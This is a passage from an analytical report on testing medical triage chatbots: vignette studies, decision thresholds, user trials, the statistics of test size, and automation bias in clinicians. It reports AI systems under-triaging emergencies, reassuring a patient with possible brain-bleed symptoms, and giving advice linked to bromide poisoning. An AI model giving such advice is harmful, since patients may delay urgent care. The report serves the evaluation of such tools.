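A tester who used only one version of the man's case would have concluded that the safeguard either always worked or never did. Other chatbots also respond unreliably to crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### The same cases in other formats

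Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that the forced letter and the ban on questions had shaped the 52 percent. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took one variant of each of the 60 published vignettes and gave them to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original wording and a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, with the same facts, and asked for the answer either as a letter or in free text. Two language models converted the free text to the four-level scale. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models together under-triaged this share of cases:

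| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording | 21% | 50% |

Every "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, so the 50 percent does not confirm the original result. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or could not be checked. The original scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the scoring models put this advice in the slower category. Xiao and colleagues' scale has a separate level for same-day care. When the same message required a letter as the answer, all 12 answers were "emergency department".

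In a separate experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency department in 0, 16 and 24 percent of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100 percent when they answered in free text. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. So neither format reliably gives lower or higher scores. Across all 60 vignettes the differences were small, with accuracy between 79 and 84 percent.

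These results make it hard to defend 52 percent as a general failure rate for AI triage, but they do not disprove that figure for ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because it was not available in their region. Their main comparison left out 15 of the 16 variants. On the four variants they did use, ChatGPT Health had originally missed one emergency, so their 17 percent should be compared with 25 percent, not 52. When they ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 16 of 32 responses. A miss rate of about half can therefore occur in another model too, and misses were more common when the message included a misleading remark.

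The asthma case without measurements remained difficult in every format. With the original prompt, the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 attempts. The physician who checked a sample of answers for the Macquarie group doubted that the patient had to go there, because he could speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler. But Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. Doctors have to agree on what this patient needs before anyone counts the misses.

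Another limit of vignette tests is that they end with the system's answer. Most of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes (34 of 48) made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. In real use, the patient may reply with a glucose value, or may have no meter and go to bed. Vignettes also supply facts that people leave out when they describe their own symptoms, as an Oxford trial with members of the public found.

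### Recognizing an emergency and deciding to act on it

A program can miss an emergency because it estimates the danger poorly or because it has a high threshold for acting on that estimate. For example, it may correctly estimate that a patient has a 30 percent chance of needing emergency care and still advise waiting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used the ChatGPT Health vignettes to separate these two causes, prompting models for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another.

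Suppose a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, and a patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care. The expected harm is *p* × *k* if the program doesn't send the patient and 1 − *p* if it does. Sending the patient is better when *p* × *k* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is larger than 1 / (1 + *k*). If a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the program should send everyone whose probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If an unnecessary trip is ten times as bad as a miss, it should send only people above about 91 percent.

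The models ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95 percent of the time. Their default thresholds for sending a patient to the emergency department varied widely. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies and wrongly sent about 10 percent of the other cases to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12 to 28 percent of the other cases. ChatGPT Health reportedly used GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary trips.

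A high threshold therefore explains much, but not all, of the original result. At the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have. Yamin and colleagues could not examine why, because OpenAI has not published the product's instructions and the version in the study is no longer available. Their figures of 94 to 100 percent also come from the same four emergency vignettes, so they provide little evidence of how models handle emergencies other than asthma and ketoacidosis.

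It matters to buyers of such a program who chose *k*, because the program's decisions imply a value even if nobody set one, and that value can change with the model or its settings. Stating a value in the prompt helped most of the more capable models, but the Claude models adjusted less than instructed, and most models gave inaccurate probabilities even when they ranked cases well. Yamin and colleagues therefore propose that a hospital use a sample of its own reviewed cases to find the threshold that gives the balance it wants.

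A change to the prompt can also make things worse. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, prompting the model Claude Haiku 4.5 cut over-triage from 41.5 to 22.2 percent but raised under-triage from 5.2 to 14.8 percent. Someone who counted only unnecessary referrals would have called that an improvement.

### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

Psychiatric cases offer few measurements, so a chatbot has to judge urgency from what people write. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. A language model wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. For each vignette, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one long message, chose a level and stated how confident it was.

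The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the explanations for these misses described severe deterioration but cited the lack of active suicidal intent or violence. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots chose the right level for people who needed an assessment within a week only about 20 percent of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more, so they caught more emergencies partly because they had a lower threshold for rating any case as urgent.

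All 23 misses came with high stated confidence, so a clinic that asked staff to review only the low-confidence answers would have found none of them. The ratings contained almost no information, because 95.6 percent of them were high. If confidence were unrelated to errors, there would still be about a 36 percent chance (0.956 to the power of 23) that all 23 misses would be rated high, so the result does not show that the chatbots were especially confident when they were wrong.

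Some newer models may do better in this respect. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test based on hospital records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they placed a patient from one of the two most urgent categories in one of the two least urgent. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a nurse might therefore work with some models but not others, so a hospital would have to test it on the model it uses.

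The correct answers in the psychiatric test are also less certain than a single percentage suggests. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same one agreed only 63 percent of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted a vignette as an emergency only if at least three quarters of the clinicians had rated it as one, the chatbots missed 8.1 percent of the emergencies. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells its own health assistant.

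According to the same paper, OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, also answered the ChatGPT Health vignettes and under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies. It did so only in the versions without measurements, whereas measurements had made ChatGPT Health slightly worse on emergencies. So one product's results are a poor guide to another's, even on identical cases.

### Breathing problems and real hospital records

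Xiao and colleagues' respiratory comparison comes closer to ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers typed 150 questions into the public websites of three chatbots, which answered in free text. Two thirds of the questions came from inquiries that patients had posted online. Fifty questions were low risk, 50 moderate and 50 high, and every high-risk question called for an ambulance or an immediate trip to the emergency department. Of the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

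All three models did better on low-risk questions. Xiao and colleagues judged 96 percent of ChatGPT-5.5's low-risk answers clinically acceptable, but only 78 percent of its high-risk answers. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 88 and 58 percent. A company that tested its product mainly on everyday questions about coughs and inhalers would therefore get a better result than if it had tested mainly high-risk questions.

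The researchers asked every question again about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically equivalent advice both times for 94 percent of the questions, Gemini for 89 percent and Grok for 85 percent. In nine cases across the three chatbots, the second answer contradicted the first. A tester who asks each question only once will therefore miss some of the dangerous answers a patient could receive.

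A program can be consistent and still be unsafe. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two experimental triage tools, one a language model with a prompt and the other a similar model with added rules. Each tool assessed 40 vignettes 20 times. The tool with rules gave each vignette the same urgency level in every run, while the other gave its most common answer in 85 percent of runs on average. But on 10,030 cases from real hospital records, the tool with rules under-triaged 29.8 percent and the other 13.1 percent.

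Both tools did worst on the most urgent patients, which their averages don't show. The tools used the five-level scale common in American emergency departments, on which level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once. The better tool rated 67 percent of level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, and the tool with rules did so for 85 percent. When the better tool made this error, it was almost always off by one level, which would still put the patient near the front of the line. The tool with rules placed 45 percent of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, among patients who can usually wait.

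### How many emergencies a test needs

A program that misses no emergencies in a test may still miss some in use. If it misses a share *p* of all emergencies, the chance that it catches all *n* independent emergencies in a test is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that gives a perfect result a 5 percent chance. For 300 emergencies, that limit is about 1 percent, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. Dividing 3 by the number of emergencies approximates the limit.

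| Independent emergencies, none missed | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that receives 10,000 emergencies a year could pass the 300-case test and still miss 100 of them. If one caller in a hundred has an emergency, a test set that reflects ordinary callers needs about 30,000 cases to include 300 emergencies. Testers therefore need to supplement the representative set with a separate set that contains more emergencies.

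Independence matters just as much. The 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health came from four vignettes with 16 variants each, and variants of one case tend to succeed or fail together. ChatGPT Health failed on 15 of the 16 variants of asthma without measurements and on none of the variants of ketoacidosis without blood tests. A standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per case and *ρ* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The four results in the table above give a *ρ* of about 0.6, which makes the 64 responses equivalent to 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.6), or about six independent ones. If all 64 were independent, the 52 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With six, the margin is about 40 points, so the true rate for emergencies of this kind could be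 anywhere from about 12 to 92 percent.

The same reasoning weakens the favorable result on textbook emergencies, because the 128 correct responses cover only four conditions. If each condition counts as one independent trial, a perfect score is compatible with a program that fails on half of all such conditions.

Weilnhammer and colleagues made this kind of correction. Their 415 psychiatric trials came from 28 emergency vignettes and 15 chatbots, and their 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 1.8 to 15.9 percent. An interval that ignored the repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots would have run from about 4 to 8 percent, much narrower than the evidence supports.

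Developers can avoid reading such numbers too favorably by setting the pass mark before the test. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* did this for the program Personal Health Assistant. The program could pass only if the whole confidence interval for its under-triage rate on urgent cases lay below 5 percent. It under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9 percent, with an interval from 4.6 to 9.8 percent, and so failed. It would have failed even with 16 misses, or 3.9 percent, because the interval would still have extended above 5 percent. The program easily met its limit for over-triage.

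A passing result applies only to the model version tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models in four model families, and the share of emergencies caught rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The newer Gemini Pro model was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than its predecessor but caught slightly fewer emergencies. No triage test of a model released since September 2026 appears to have been published yet, so a hospital that installs one of these models has to run its own test cases, and run them again after each update.

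## Testing it with members of the public

Unlike a researcher with a vignette, a person at home has to decide which facts to type, make sense of the reply and then act on it. The best evidence on those steps comes from a randomized trial at the University of Oxford, published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues).

### The Oxford trial

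The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o for one group, Llama 3 for another and Command R+ for the third. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

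Participants read up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they chose a next step on a five-level scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct next step for every scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

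When the researchers gave the chatbots the full text of a scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in at most 34.5 percent. The control group did better, at 47 percent according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. People with a chatbot chose the right next step in at most 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right in 20 percent. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

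In an emergency, choosing the right next step matters more than naming the condition, because a patient who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets one. The widely reported fall from 95 to 35 percent applies only to naming conditions, and the gap was much smaller for next steps. On their own, the chatbots chose the right next step in only 56.3 percent of cases, so even a participant who gave them every fact and followed their advice exactly would often have been wrong.

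All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the one it supplied. The results may not hold for current models.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see at what point the right answer disappeared.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
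| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

The figure in the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one person with the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and was told it might be indigestion. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause,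 and got similarly limited answers. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) also found incomplete descriptions and leading questions among 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another advised a participant in a British study to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

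The larger loss, at least 31 points for each model, came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and 34 percent of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39 percent were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

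Two participants given the scenario about a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of brain bleed, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal for a real patient.

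Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes alter the answer so much. The missing word was important, though, because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would ask how quickly the pain had started. GPT-4o's reply could have included the same question, and should not have reassured the second participant without an answer to it.

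A trial in Berlin shows that better symptom descriptions alone may not be enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 27 vignettes from real patients who had described their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. The researchers entered the symptoms and showed 600 people the resulting advice, so participants could not leave anything out. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care before and after seeing the advice.

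Advice from Ada, a symptom checker, raised the share of correct choices from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. With ChatGPT's advice, the share barely changed, going from 54.8 to 54.2 percent. Either ChatGPT's advice was no better than people's own judgment, or people did not follow it when it was better. The researchers picked Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier studies, so its result does not carry over to symptom checkers in general. The trial took place in March 2024, which makes it even older than the Oxford trial.

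The form of the advice may also matter. Some of the people Kopka and colleagues interviewed felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. *CARE-Bench* reproduces a chatbot's reply to a vague question about dizziness that combines self-care tips, warnings about when to seek urgent care, and a request for more details. Each part is reasonable, but a dizzy person would struggle to work out what to do now.

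### Why exam scores and simulated patients gave no warning

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score on a condition with the scores of the people who had used that model. These scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

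An exam question already contains the relevant symptoms and a short list of possible answers. The model doesn't have to find missing information or persuade anyone. These models already had the medical knowledge, so a harder exam would have measured more of what they were good at.

Simulated patients, which seem closer to real use, did much better than the real participants. GPT-4o played the patient and was given the scenario and told to use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It chose the right next step in 57.3 percent of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent.

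Simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the next step, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients' choices of next step were either all correct or all wrong. Real people's choices varied much more, because people notice and leave out different things.

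Developers still use simulated patients. Heerschap and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of two triage tools had a language model play the patient and answer follow-up questions using the case record. Such a simulation can reveal that a tool never asks about sudden onset, but not whether a frightened person would understand the question or follow the advice.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

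No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that newer models are significantly better at health questions and make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. In June 2026 the company reported that its free model had caught up with its most advanced ones on health (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Both claims rest on OpenAI's own evaluations, not on trials with users.

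Newer models would probably improve the choice of next step somewhat, because the 2024 models often got it wrong even with all the facts, and newer models have done better on vignettes. Better medical knowledge has less room to help with naming conditions, where any gain would have to come from asking better questions and giving clearer advice.

One study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), suggests that having a chatbot ask questions can work. It tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot based on the 2025 model Gemini 2.5, with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Before their appointments, AMIE asked them about their symptoms, summarized their answers and invited corrections. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three did in 75 percent.

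These patients apparently told AMIE much of what it needed to know. But clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and participants had to speak English as their primary language and use a device other than a phone. The doctors received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. All the patients already had an appointment, so the study could not measure whether AMIE helped them decide to seek care. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, but by the rule for perfect results in the previous section, about 3 chats in 100 could still need stopping.

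Other studies of newer systems measure different outcomes. Eight of ten people in a Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), preferred a chatbot that asked questions before answering, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether a short instruction makes models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans, but does not involve members of the public. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four eligible studies of tools for patients, and all four tools followed fixed rules.

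Two trials could help to answer the question. In the larger one, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people in mainland China each answered one of 48 vignettes before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine, according to its registry entry. The trial finished on July 1, 2025, but the entry gives no results. The other, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is still recruiting. It compares a standard chatbot with a structured one meant to fix incomplete descriptions and misread advice.

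### What single cases can show

Individual stories describe both harm and benefit from asking ChatGPT about health. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT about avoiding chloride, read that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in the hospital. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper story about a child whose chronic pain ChatGPT explained after 17 doctors had failed to.

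Neither story is about a chatbot that delayed emergency care or got someone to a hospital in time. Such cases would be hard to document. If someone dies at home after a reassuring answer, relatives may never learn of the conversation, and if the reassurance was correct, there is nothing to report. Even a full transcript wouldn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The man with bromide poisoning, for example, had studied nutrition and had decided to experiment on himself.

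A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible, and testers can turn it into a test question. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, and none repeated the mistake. But individual cases cannot show how often a failure happens. Science News reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day. If, hypothetically, one in a million led to serious harm, there would be nearly 15,000 cases a year. Even if newspapers reported a new case every day, that would not show whether chatbots are more or less dangerous than search engines.

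### From the chatbot to a dispatcher

A chatbot that recognizes an emergency can urge the user to call for help, give the number and explain what to do until help arrives. But as of 2026, general chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911 or silently notify a dispatcher. A former dispatcher explains in an opinion piece for Police1 why connecting chatbots to 911 would be difficult.

Dispatchers need an address, but a chat service often doesn't have a reliable one. It can estimate a location from the internet connection, but hotel Wi-Fi, borrowed devices and software that hides the user's location make the estimate too uncertain for sending an ambulance. The alert also has to reach the right one of many local 911 centers. If the details are unclear, the dispatcher has to call back, but the account may have only a throwaway email address. A program might also mistake song lyrics or dark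 humor for a suicide note and send police to someone's home. People already misuse 911 to send police to other people's homes deliberately.

Even a very accurate program would raise many false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of a million conversations involve an emergency, and that the program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Dispatchers would receive about 1,090 alerts, of which about 1,000 would be false. The program's specificity would be 99.9 percent, but its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real emergencies, would be about 8 percent.

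The Police1 article proposes four ways around these obstacles:

- Users could create a safety profile in advance, with a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts. In a crisis the chatbot would ask permission to use it. This helps with location and call-back, but only for people who signed up, and a home address is useless if they are somewhere else and have not shared their location.
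- The chatbot could connect the user to a crisis counselor, who would decide whether to call 911. A person would then filter out false alarms. That suits suicidal thoughts better than a heart attack, where the extra step costs time.
- Newer 911 networks, which carry data as well as voice, could accept alerts from chatbots in a standard format. Each alert would state its source, location and level of confidence, and each center would decide whether to accept them. This is the only proposal that could help someone who stops replying before agreeing to anything, but it also exposes centers most directly to the false alarms.
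- The chat window could show a button that dials the local emergency number. The chatbot could then prompt the user to confirm the address and stay on the screen during the call.

The button is the easiest to build, because the user makes an ordinary emergency call and the chatbot company does not have to route the call. Showing the button all the time would be safer than waiting for the program to detect a crisis, because the crisis banner appeared erratically when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health. The company would also have to make sure the number is right for the user's country. A user trial can test the button along with the advice by measuring how many people given an emergency scenario press it and how long they take.

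### A protocol for a user trial

The following plan combines the stronger features of these studies and tries to avoid their weaknesses.

1. **Recruit the people who will use the system.** The Oxford groups matched the makeup of the UK's adult population, while the Berlin participants were about 31 years old on average. A trial of an emergency tool needs older people, people who read with difficulty or speak another language at home, and relatives describing someone else's symptoms. Let them use their own phones.

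2. **Choose many different emergencies, and mix in harmless cases.** Start from real patients' descriptions, as the Berlin researchers did, and have doctors agree on the right next step beforehand. Present some cases as a video or with an actor, because a written scenario gives participants phrases to copy.

3. **Compare the system with what people do now.** Assign participants at random to the system or to their usual methods, and record their decision before and after. Also give the system the full text of every case. The difference between its own score and its users' score shows how much is lost in the conversation. For context, lay people chose correctly in 47 to 62 percent of cases across the studies that Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed.

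4. **Make the participant's decision the main result.** For emergencies, this is the share of participants who choose emergency care. Report unnecessary emergency visits separately. For each conversation, record which key facts the participant gave, whether the system asked for the missing ones, what it advised and what the participant thought it had advised. Satisfaction is a poor substitute. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

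5. **Recruit enough people.** To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent in the share choosing emergency care, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 350 answers to emergency cases. Detecting a rise to 65 percent takes nearly 1,500. More participants do not make up for too few kinds of emergency, so spread the answers over dozens of cases.

6. **Fix the rules before starting.** Publish the pass mark, including how much worse than people's usual methods the system may be on emergencies, and keep the same version throughout. Count everyone assigned to a group. The Oxford researchers replaced 98 participants because the chatbots had failed to respond, which is reasonable in a study of advice. In an emergency, a chatbot that doesn't answer has failed the patient, so count those cases as failures. The Chinese trial excluded chatbot users who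 finished in under six minutes but search engine users only if they finished in under three, which could make the groups less comparable.

7. **Move to real patients only after a pass, and under supervision.** In Boston, a physician watched each chat live and had instructions to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, potentially harmful advice or a request to end it. The physician then corrected any errors with the patient. A trial that admits possible emergencies also needs a confirmed location and phone number for each patient before the chat begins, so that the supervisor can send an ambulance.

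## Testing it with doctors and nurses

Hospitals that use decision-support software rely on their staff to catch its mistakes. Doctors and nurses know more than the public, but they are busy, and most of the advice they see is correct. Researchers test how often they catch mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they decide.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls errors of commission and omission. It is an error of commission if a nurse sends a man with a heart attack to the waiting room because the program rated him "not urgent", and an error of omission if a nurse does not check on a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded.

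### Planting known mistakes

Researchers measure both errors by writing cases with known answers and deciding in advance which ones the software will get wrong. For a program that flags emergencies, a complete test needs four kinds of case:

| The patient has | The software | Staff decisions reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency | Flags it | How much a correct alert helps |
| An emergency | Stays silent | Errors of omission |
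| No emergency | Flags one | Errors of commission |
| No emergency | Stays silent | How often staff raise a false alarm themselves |

Some participants should also judge the same cases without the software. The harm from wrong advice is how much less accurate participants are when they receive it than when they work without the software. Many experiments have no such group and compare only correct advice with wrong advice, so their results combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

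*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment of this kind, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done on the same mammograms without suggestions.

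More recent experiments also found that experience helps. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases with a good estimate and 45.3 percent with a bad one. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored about 90 percent with either kind of estimate.

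The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often made the wrong decision anyway. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 3, compared with 4 for the correct ones. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a 1.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which makes the harm from wrong advice easier to isolate. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had so few readers that one unusually careful or careless person could change the result considerably.

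### Doctors with a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to dismiss than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how wrong chatbot recommendations affect diagnosis by 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

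The group given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, against 90.5 percent, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the gap in the flawed cases was about twice as large, roughly 37 points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so only a minority avoided the flawed advice by not looking at it.

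The trial's results cover only 44 participants, although its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in the simulation significantly below what people achieved unaided.

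Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used errors that the software made by itself instead of planting them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o, based on 40 difficult cases. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctor could see its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

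Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 74.6 percent of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3 percent when the suggestions were hidden. Consultations took 10.7 percent longer with the assistant. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 where it was hidden.

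This trial is especially useful because its hidden suggestions show that doctors often make the same mistake as the software without seeing its advice, since the same symptoms mislead both. Without that comparison, readers would have blamed the software for all 29 matches. The remaining difference, about 17 percentage points after adjustment, could be due to chance. The assistant's benefit outside the simulation is also uncertain, because the doctors without it could not look anything up, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes it.

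### Nurses and emergency staff

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes the largest experiment with nurses, which used a task close to emergency work. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate predictions from an algorithm improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. The most inaccurate predictions did more harm than the accurate ones did good, worsening performance by more than 100 percent, even when the screen also showed data that did not support the prediction. However, most participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to establish whether qualified staff resist bad predictions better.

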